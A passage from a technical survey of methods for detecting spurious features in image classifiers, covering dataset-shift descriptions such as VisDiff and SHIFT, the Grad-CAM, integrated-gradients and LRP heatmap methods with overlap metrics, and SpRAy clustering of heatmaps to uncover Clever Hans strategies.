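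These datasets are unusually favourable, because the programs that generated the images recorded every property that varies. Even so, the concept predictor got only 52% of rotations right in dSprites, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. In the other dataset, 3dshapes, it predicted every concept perfectly, but the full concept bottleneck model reached only 91% accuracy on the final task, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. In photographs, a change in a property that nobody listed as a concept could go undetected or be mistaken for a change in a related concept.

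Testing concepts one at a time also misses the balanced shift described above, because neither "water background" nor "waterbird" becomes more common. Comparing the datasets within each class detects it. This also helps with Waterbirds, where water backgrounds rise by only 24 percentage points overall, but rise by 45 points among landbirds (from 5% to 50%) and fall by 45 points among waterbirds.

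The new images rarely have class labels, and using predicted classes instead can hide much of the change. The Waterbirds network of You and colleagues misclassifies 64.3% of landbirds on water as waterbirds. If its test accuracy in each subgroup applied to both datasets, the share of water backgrounds among images it classifies as landbirds would rise from 3% to 25%, about half the true increase. A classifier's own predictions become less useful for this comparison as it relies more strongly on the background.

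Recent methods don't require hand-labelled concepts or a list of concepts in advance. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each representation using a few active units out of a very large number, and many of the units respond to a single recognisable thing. A multimodal language model then names each unit from the images that activate it most. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares the distribution of each unit's activations in two datasets and ranks the units by how much they differ. The names are a model's guesses, so someone has to check them against the images. The units also come from CLIP's representations, so a large difference doesn't mean that the deployed classifier uses the concept.

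### Describing the difference in words

VisDiff, a method by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, looks for sentences that are true of more images in set A than in set B. It has two parts, a proposer and a ranker:

1. Draw 20 random images from each set and have a captioning model describe each one.
2. Give both lists of captions to a language model, GPT-4 in the original work, and ask it for possible differences. Repeat with new samples and pool the answers.
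3. For every image in both full sets, use CLIP to measure how well the image matches each proposed description.
4. Rank the descriptions by how well these match scores separate A from B, measured by AUC, and discard those whose average scores do not differ significantly.

The ranker is necessary because a sample of 20 images can suggest a difference that doesn't hold for the whole set.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Of these, 150 came from web searches, at three levels of difficulty. An easy pair might contrast dogs with cats in a park, and a hard pair might contrast people practising yoga with people meditating in the mountains. GPT-4 scored whether each answer matched the known difference, giving half a point for a partial match. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human judges.

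| Difficulty | Score of the top answer | Best score among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

In these pairs, every image in one set has the feature and no image in the other does. The difference is much less clear-cut in a subgroup shift. Dunlap and colleagues also swapped some images between the sets of the hard pairs. When they swapped 30%, so that 70% of one set and 30% of the other had the feature, the top answer's score fell from 63% to 49%.

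Smaller shifts are harder for both parts of VisDiff. If a subgroup grows from 5% to 15% of the data, the proposer will see on average one such image among 20 old ones and three among 20 new ones. For the ranker, suppose a description separates the subgroup from all other images with an AUC of $U$. When the subgroup's share rises from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the description separates the two datasets with an AUC of

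$$0.5 + (\beta - \alpha)(U - 0.5).$$

Even a perfect description, with $U = 1$, would score only 0.55 for a rise from 5% to 15%. It would score 0.725 for landbirds alone in Waterbirds, where water backgrounds rise from 5% to 50%. An engineer can also make the difference clearer by giving VisDiff only the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to each dataset.

A real example is ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that researchers collected in 2019 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Models trained on ImageNet were 11–14% less accurate on it, for unclear reasons. VisDiff's top description of the new set was "photos taken from Instagram". All ImageNet photographs predate 2012, but some in ImageNetV2 date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain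 part of the drop, but they did not measure whether Instagram-style photographs cause more errors.

To learn about a model, the user can split images into two sets by how the model behaves on them. Dunlap and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that two ResNets both misclassified with photographs they got right, and the leading descriptions of the difference mentioned people interacting with objects. They then used an object detector to find images with people and measured accuracy separately on images with and without them. The ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate with people and 70.0% without, and the larger ResNet-101 was 68.8% and 72.3% accurate. These gaps of about three points support the description but can explain only a small part of the errors.

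*RadDiff* (2026) adapts VisDiff's approach to radiology images, and *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the individual captions with a graph summarising each set, which gave better results in five of six comparisons. Test data with known answers are still scarce. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) found that, of the existing domain-shift datasets it considered, only MetaShift had both explicit descriptions of the differences and enough image sets. Dunlap and colleagues had judged MetaShift too noisy for this purpose.

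### Mapping one dataset onto the other

A shift can also be described as a set of edits that would make the old data look like the new data. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, start from a method that sorts the old examples into clusters and moves all the examples in a cluster by the same amount. Let $P$ be the old data, $Q$ the new data and $M(P)$ the old data after the edits. The quality of the mapping is

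$$\text{PE} = 1 - \frac{W^2(M(P), Q)}{W^2(P, Q)},$$

where PE stands for "percent explained" and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the points of one dataset to obtain the other. Edits that halve this distance explain 75% of the shift, because the formula squares it.

A mapping can score well overall and still give a useless explanation. In one example, the old dataset contains people with low incomes and the new one contains people with high incomes. The mapping with the best overall score explained 87% of the difference, partly by changing people's sex, but only 73.6% of the difference among women. Stein and colleagues therefore choose the mapping that scores highest on its worst group, using groups the user defines beforehand. The new mapping changed age and education instead of sex, and explained 81.8% of the difference among women and 86.6% overall.

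For images, Stein and colleagues caption each photograph and count the words in the caption. An edit then adds or removes words, and an image generator produces a picture from the edited words. In a test on mammals from ImageNet, the ordinary method removed "horns" from a cluster of mostly antelopes, added "spiky" and produced something close to porcupines. The new method, which treated rodents and hoofed animals as separate groups, turned the antelopes into horses.

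The measured results on images were weak. The share explained rose from 4.5% to 12.3% overall and from −16.6% to −4.7% in the worst group. A negative share means the edits moved the group further from its target.

The choice of groups is especially important for a subgroup shift. If each group is a class, such as landbirds, an edit could replace "forest" with "lake" in some captions. This would describe the change readably, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that individual images had changed, when the new data just contain more images of one kind. If each group is a class on one background, only the proportions of the groups change, so there is nothing to explain and the score would divide by a distance of zero.

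### Finding which subgroup's predictions changed

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the data. It splits the data with a decision tree and uses Shapley values to divide the total change among the changes in proportions at the splits. The proportion at each split is a conditional probability, such as the share of landbirds that appear on water. Overall subgroup shares would work less well because they must add up to one, so one cannot change without changing others.

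Suppose the network of You and colleagues keeps its published test accuracy in each Waterbirds subgroup when the subgroup proportions change. Moving from the training proportions to the test proportions would then raise the share of images the network labels "waterbird" from 26.5% to 43.2%, although the true share of waterbirds falls slightly. The table shows two ways to divide this rise of 16.6 percentage points, depending on which property the tree splits on first.

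| Background first | Effect | Bird first | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on water, 26% to 50% | +17.4 | Waterbirds among all images, 23% to 22% | −0.7 |
| Waterbirds among images on water, 85% to 22% | −7.7 | Water among waterbirds, 95% to 50% | −4.0 |
| Waterbirds among images on land, 2% to 22% | +6.9 | Water among landbirds, 5% to 50% | +21.3 |

Both divisions are correct, but the one on the right is easier to act on because it traces the false "waterbird" labels to landbirds on water. Bewley and colleagues warn that a factor's score depends on which other factors are in the analysis.

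For a neural network, ShapShift fits a separate tree to approximate how the network's predictions changed, and reports how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained. In tests on 250 shifts in US census data, the unexplained part averaged below 6% for every type of model. The tree may attribute some of the change to a feature the network doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The method also requires features that people can interpret, so using it on images would first require a reliable way to extract concepts.

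### Finding which subgroup's accuracy changed

With labels for the new data, an engineer can look for a loss of accuracy directly. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separates a loss due to different inputs from a loss due to a different relation between inputs and labels. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in the old data, $Z_1(x)$ the same in the new data, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ averages over the old and new inputs. The change in average loss is

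$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]}_{\text{different labels for the same inputs}}.$$

Whether a shift is a change in the inputs or in the labels can depend on what $x$ contains. An increase in landbirds on water is a change in the inputs if $x$ is the whole photograph. It is a change in the labels if $x$ records only the background, because most photographs with water used to show waterbirds and most now show landbirds. For the network in the last example, accuracy on all images with water would fall from 87% to 49%.

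SHIFT first tests whether either cause has reduced performance too much in any subgroup. The user sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest performance loss that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the most suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it, so that the search does not produce false alarms. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each dataset, it detected a harmful change in inputs 94% of the time, compared with 46% for an MMD test. For a harmful change in labels, the figures were 56% and 6%.

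If the first test is positive, SHIFT looks for variables that could explain the loss. It flags a variable unless the data rule out that a change in that variable alone explains the loss in every subgroup. With little data, it therefore tends to flag too many variables, and a person still has to work out which one is responsible.

In one case, a model for predicting hospital readmissions lost 6.1% accuracy on average when it was used at a hospital serving poorer patients instead of an academic hospital. The loss was 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. Once they corrected this discrepancy, the test no longer found a significant loss due to different inputs.

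In another case, SHIFT pointed to demographic variables when a model for predicting public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and those variables gave an AUC of 74.8%, while retraining it on everything gave 73.0%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

The first stage of SHIFT can work with embeddings and was run on embeddings of online comments. An engineer would again need a list of named concepts to use the second stage on images.

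## Measuring which image regions a classifier uses

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are common ways to make a heatmap that attributes a classifier's prediction to regions of the image. With a mask of the object in each image, an engineer can turn each heatmap into a number, such as the share of the attribution that falls on a bird, and compare that number across thousands of images.

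### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where learned patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight these maps by their effect on a class and add them up. Let $y^c$ be the score of class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i, j)$ of a grid with $Z$ cells. The weight of each feature map and the resulting heatmap are

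$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The maximum removes evidence against the class, so a blank cell may be irrelevant or may have counted against the prediction. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide.

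### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures the effect of a tiny change in that pixel, and this effect can be zero even when the pixel matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

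Their method averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t\,(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says it is still the most widely used method of its family.

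The choice of baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. A classifier could therefore rely on a very dark lake even though the lake hardly shows up on the attribution map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ has value $x_i$ and reaches neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

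$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The two-feature bird classifier described earlier is a single neuron with weight 2 on the background and 1 on the bird. For a typical waterbird on water, the background signal is 2 and the bird signal is 1, so they contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP divides the output in proportion to these contributions, so the background gets a relevance score of 4 and the bird gets 1. For a landbird on water, the bird signal is −1 and the output is 3. The background then gets 4 and the bird −1. In both cases, the scores add up to the output. The negative score means that the bird counted against "waterbird".

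The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9, a relevance of 1 would split into 40 and −39. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 1, the waterbird's relevance of 5 would split into 3.33 and 0.83, and the remaining 0.83 would be lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the rule with ε in the final layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

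Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is built. Two networks that give the same output for every possible image can get different LRP maps.

| Method | What it requires | Detail | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | Coarse grid | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel gradients and a baseline image | Single pixels | Output minus baseline output |
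| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each layer | Single pixels | The class score, exactly or approximately |

### Choosing the target class

All three methods explain the score of one class at a time. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map that highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and one that highlighted the dog for "boxer".

When an image is misclassified, it helps to make one map for the predicted class and another for the true class. Suppose a network labels a woodpecker over a lake as a waterbird. One feature map responds to water and has weight 2 for "waterbird", and another responds to the woodpecker's bill and has weight −1. In the "waterbird" map, a lake cell with activation 3 scores 6, and a bill cell with activation 4 scores −4, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. If the weights for "landbird" are the exact opposite, the lake cell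 scores 0 in the "landbird" map and the bill cell scores 4. An engineer who looked only at the "landbird" map would conclude that the network had used the bird.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares the two maps for misclassified hand signs. Both peaked on the fingers, but the map for the predicted class was broader and also covered the palm. The paper attributes the remaining errors to signs that look almost alike, not to the background.

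A region can also raise both class scores equally. It will then be bright on both maps even though it doesn't affect the decision, which depends on the difference between the scores. Explaining that difference directly avoids the problem.

### From a heatmap to a number

The grid below is a made-up heatmap for a duck on a lake. The duck occupies the four cells in bold, and the lake fills the bottom row.

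| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **3** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the share of attribution inside the mask. The duck's cells add up to 14 and the whole grid to 30, so the share is 47%. The duck covers a quarter of the picture, so a uniform map would give it 25%. Dividing 47% by 25% gives 1.9, a fairer figure for comparing subgroups whose objects differ in size.

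Other measures first apply a threshold to get a set $S$ of highlighted cells, then compare it with the set $G$ that a person has marked. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, use three:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only if the two sets are identical. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the marked region that the map highlights, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the mark. All three depend heavily on the threshold:

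| Highlighted cells | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 3 or more | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 4 or more | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A fourth measure, the hit rate, is the share of images whose point of highest attribution lies on the object. This image counts as a hit, even though more than half of its attribution is on the background.

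Low overlap can also come from the heatmap method. In the early 2020s, researchers tested seven methods, including the three above, on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its IoU averaged 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76% lower. The maps were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. The researchers could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the classifiers and how much from the maps.

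The classifier recognised "support devices" such as tubes, one of the ten findings, very well (AUC 0.97), but the highest point of the heatmap was on the device in only about 36% of cases. This is discouraging for using heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on chest drains.

### Sorting images by overlap

Boggust and colleagues combine the overlap scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns:

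| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The bottom row is the most useful for finding spurious features. In a Waterbirds classifier that relies on the background, gulls at sea would tend to fall under "sufficient context" and woodpeckers over a lake under "distractor". The explanations would highlight the water in both groups, which suggests that the correct and wrong answers have a common cause.

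Boggust and colleagues tried this with a dermatologist and a melanoma classifier with 82% balanced accuracy. They made the heatmaps with LIME, which alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. They kept the five regions that most supported the predicted class. The "sufficient context" images included benign lesions that the classifier had recognised by artefacts. These artefacts occurred only in benign images, so the classifier could fail on a malignant lesion with the same artefact. The dermatologist said, "I would discard the model," after seeing how many images were in the sufficient context group and among the distractors.

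On the "context dependent" images, the classifier used both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist judged these images differently because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. The overlap scores helped find both groups, but telling which one was a problem required medical knowledge.

*Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest* (Singh, Li and colleagues at Google, 2020) compared overlap across diagnoses and demographic groups. The classifier assigned cases to 26 skin conditions or "other", with 66% accuracy. For 1,309 cases, three people marked the relevant region of each photograph, and the researchers kept the area on which a majority agreed. They compared this area with integrated gradients maps in two ways. The first, the Dice score, $2|G \cap S| / (|G| + |S|)$, is closely related to IoU and would be 0.6 for the duck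 at the middle threshold. The second, a rank correlation, compares the full map with the marked region, so it needs no threshold.

The maps often highlighted normal anatomy, such as hair, nails and lips. These features could be spurious, but they also show which body part is pictured, which may help with diagnosis. Singh and colleagues planned to use the results to decide what further data to collect. A case could include up to six photographs, and they kept only the highest score, so one good map could hide several suspicious ones.

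All these measures require someone to mark a region in each image. Clustering the heatmaps themselves avoids this step.

### Scoring individual neurons

The same overlap measures can be applied to a single neuron. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) matched neurons to attributes such as a dog's floppy ears, and found that neurons that overlapped well with an attribute on a few images also overlapped well with it on other images of the same class.

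Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, use overlap to look for neurons that respond to a spurious feature. For neuron $i$ in the network's last layer before the classification, they make a Grad-CAM map for each of $N$ images, with the neuron's output in place of a class score. They apply a threshold to get a map $b_{ij}$ of zeros and ones for image $j$ and compare it with a mask $m_j$ of the spurious feature. The neuron's spurious score is

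$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

where the inner sums run over pixels and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. This is the average saliency coverage, with the spurious region in place of the object.

They tested it with 50 training images from each of two datasets, Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images. In the ISIC training set, a coloured patch appears beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For the test set, they inserted patches beside malignant lesions, and these images became the worst-performing subgroup. Neurons in a ResNet-18 scored from 0 to 0.8. Those above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch and those below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion, while those in between highlighted either one, depending on the image.

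Disconnecting the neurons above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Other repairs worked much better, with very different effects on the average score:

| Network and treatment, ISIC | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 37% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, last layer retrained on balanced subgroups | 71% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, connections pruned throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |
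| Vision transformer, standard training | 16% | 0.23 |
| Vision transformer, last layer retrained on balanced subgroups | 76% | 0.26 |

Retraining the last layer nearly doubled the ResNet's worst-group accuracy without changing its average spurious score much. The neurons still responded to the patch, but the classifier combined them differently. The vision transformer had a lower average spurious score than the ResNet, yet its worst-group accuracy was much lower. Le and colleagues found no clear set of patch neurons in the transformer, and its neurons' maps were spread over the whole image. The spurious score therefore measures where a neuron responds and is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on the feature.

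Le and colleagues also searched for a part of the ResNet that handled the patch. They froze the weights and pruned the network using training data that excluded benign images with patches. Accuracy became nearly the same with and without a patch, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. The removed connections evidently also carried information about cancer.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the spurious region. If the background fills three quarters of a bird photograph, a neuron that responded at random places would score 0.75, above the threshold for a "spurious" neuron in ISIC. The same neuron would score near zero if the spurious region were a small patch.

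### Why attribution to the background is not proof

An attribution map can highlight the background for several reasons other than reliance on a spurious feature. To separate some of these reasons, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, generated two versions of a set of images of 82 German traffic signs. One version showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other showed it in random surroundings. They measured the share of attribution on the sign with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding squares of the image. The table gives the results for signs viewed from the front.

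| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Usual surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

When the surroundings are random, they contain no information about the sign, yet about a third of the Kernel SHAP attribution for the two ConvNeXt networks lay outside the sign. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network needs the contrast with the background to recognise a sign's shape. Consistent with this, networks trained on signs of only one shape had 3 to 8 points more attribution on the sign, though part of the increase may be due to their simpler task, which had only 25 classes. Another likely cause of the attribution outside the sign is the size of the squares, which were 32 pixels wide and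 could include both the edge of a sign and the scenery next to it.

Training with the usual surroundings moved some attribution to the background in most comparisons, but by less than 3 points with Kernel SHAP. For ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM showed attribution moving away from the background. The networks did use the surroundings, but this did little harm. For signs seen from the front, replacing the usual surroundings with random ones lowered accuracy by only about a tenth of a point.

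Attribution can also be high for whatever stands out in an image. In a controlled test, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) found that watermarks got about twice the average attribution whether or not the model had learned to use them.

For these reasons, an object mask can't serve as ground truth for a heatmap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a classifier may use the background, and then a heatmap confined to the bird would be wrong. The paper therefore tests heatmap methods on geometric figures whose backgrounds come from the same distribution in every class, so attribution to the background is an error.

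It is also unsafe to infer that a classifier doesn't use the background because the background is dark in an attribution map. Suppose a classifier's output is the smaller of two signals, 1 for the bird and 3 for the water, and the baseline for both is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, for this function, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the smaller signal, here the bird, while Shapley values assign half to each. Integrated gradients would therefore give the water no attribution, even though removing it would reduce the output to zero.

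*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures reliance more directly by pasting objects onto backgrounds from their own class and onto random backgrounds, then comparing accuracy on the two sets. The drop in accuracy on random backgrounds measures how much the classifier depends on a suitable background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) instead covers the object and checks whether the rest of the image still triggers the class. For some ImageNet classes, it almost always does. Background responses for "basketball" often coincided with players and the court, and those for "bearskin", a tall military hat, seemed to come from uniforms.

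### Features without a region of their own

Heatmaps show where the evidence is, but not which property of those pixels the classifier used. If a bear's fur fills the same pixels as its body, a heatmap that highlights the bear could come from a classifier that uses its shape or from one that uses only the texture. The same ambiguity arises when a watermark is printed across an object. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list textures, colour casts and watermarks among the simple features that networks often rely on.

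A colour cast or blur affects every pixel, so its contribution is spread across the heatmap and mixed with those of other features. Garg and colleagues left two digit datasets out of their heatmap comparison because the spurious feature was a global property, such as colour, that no region could represent. They included Waterbirds, where one branch of their network highlighted the water and another highlighted the bird's body.

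Clark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by attributing predictions to colour channels instead of regions. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half the animal photographs and brightening half the vehicle photographs. The networks learned to use lightness, so their AUC fell from 0.97 on similar images to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. The researchers then calculated the share of attribution on the lightness channel. For four of the five attribution methods, this share was higher for brighter images but about the same whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

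An engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on a colour cast can swap the tints of the two classes and measure how many predictions change. This is better than removing all colour because the network saw both tints in training.

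## Summarising many heatmaps to find decision strategies

A heatmap explains one prediction, so an engineer who looks at a few can miss a spurious feature that occurs in only some of the images. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a line of text near the edge that credits the source. If the engineer picks ten horse heatmaps at random, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none comes from a tagged picture. If a feature appears in 2% of the images, the chance of missing it in 50 heatmaps is 36%. Even when the feature does turn up once or twice, the engineer can easily mistake it for noise.

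Grouping similar heatmaps, adding up attribution by named region, or looking for concepts inside the network is more useful than averaging the heatmaps pixel by pixel. If a tag appears in a fifth of the pictures, the average shows it at only a fifth of its brightness, and if its position varies evenly between four corners, at a twentieth in each corner.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups that look alike. Ideally, each group corresponds to one decision strategy, meaning one kind of evidence that the classifier uses for the class. The procedure is:

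1. Make a heatmap for every image of the class, using LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the later steps faster and more reliable.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is. The result is a graph with heatmaps as nodes and similarities as the strengths of the links.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix and use the gaps between them to choose the number of groups.
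5. Cluster the heatmaps and inspect some from each group alongside the original images.

Let $W$ be the matrix of similarities, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $W$. The normalised Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 highlight the horse, and heatmaps 3 and 4 highlight the tag. The similarity is 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. Every row of $W$ then adds up to 1, so $D$ is the identity matrix and

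$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = I - W.$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The first is always zero, and each further eigenvalue near zero indicates another group with only weak links to the rest. The largest gap (the eigengap) comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. The signs of the eigenvector for 0.4, (1, 1, −1, −1), put the first two heatmaps in one group and the last two in the other. If all the similarities were one third, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. The largest gap would then come after the first eigenvalue, so there would be one group.

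### What the groups revealed

On PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image patterns. Both recognised horses well, but the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the source tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older model's prediction considerably but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

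For the older model, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses: the horse and rider, the tag in portrait pictures, the tag in landscape pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. Researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this result mainly shows that the method can recover a known problem.

SpRAy's result for the aeroplane class is better evidence that the method is useful. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers padded the edges of other images. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it because SpRAy showed unusually large eigengaps for the aeroplane class. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

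### Scaling up to ImageNet

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) therefore scores each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups. The score is high if the groups' averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The paper averages the score over several clusterings, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

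They applied the method to VGG16, an older convolutional network, and checked the ranking by inspecting 103 classes for suspicious features by hand. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, the score predicted well which ones had such a feature. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, it was hardly better than guessing, and even a few of the lowest-scoring classes had one. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't rule out a suspicious feature.

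The high-scoring groups included garbage truck images with a watermark, mountain bike images with a grey border, and images of stoles (a kind of shawl) on mannequins, where the heatmaps highlighted the mannequin's head. The carton images included two different watermarks, one of them the Chinese writing that Li and colleagues later used for ImageNet-W. The laptop class had the most striking score because of a large group of near-identical product pictures.

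Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, using a spurious feature they controlled. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's training images and trained a separate network. SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white images for six digits. For five of those six, accuracy fell below 30% when every test image had the colour, which shows that the network relied on it. The network for the digit 8 also often mistook coloured digits for 8s, but its separation score was close to zero. SpRAy can therefore miss even a simple spurious feature that the network uses.

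Another of their experiments suggests why a search for unusual images would do worse. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and scored how unusual each image's activations were for its class. The score was no better than chance at picking out the patched aeroplanes (AUC 0.50). It picked out the patched images perfectly (AUC 1.00) when they instead patched images from other classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes. A frog labelled "aeroplane" stands out from the rest of its class far more than an aeroplane with a patch does.

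### A case from brain scans

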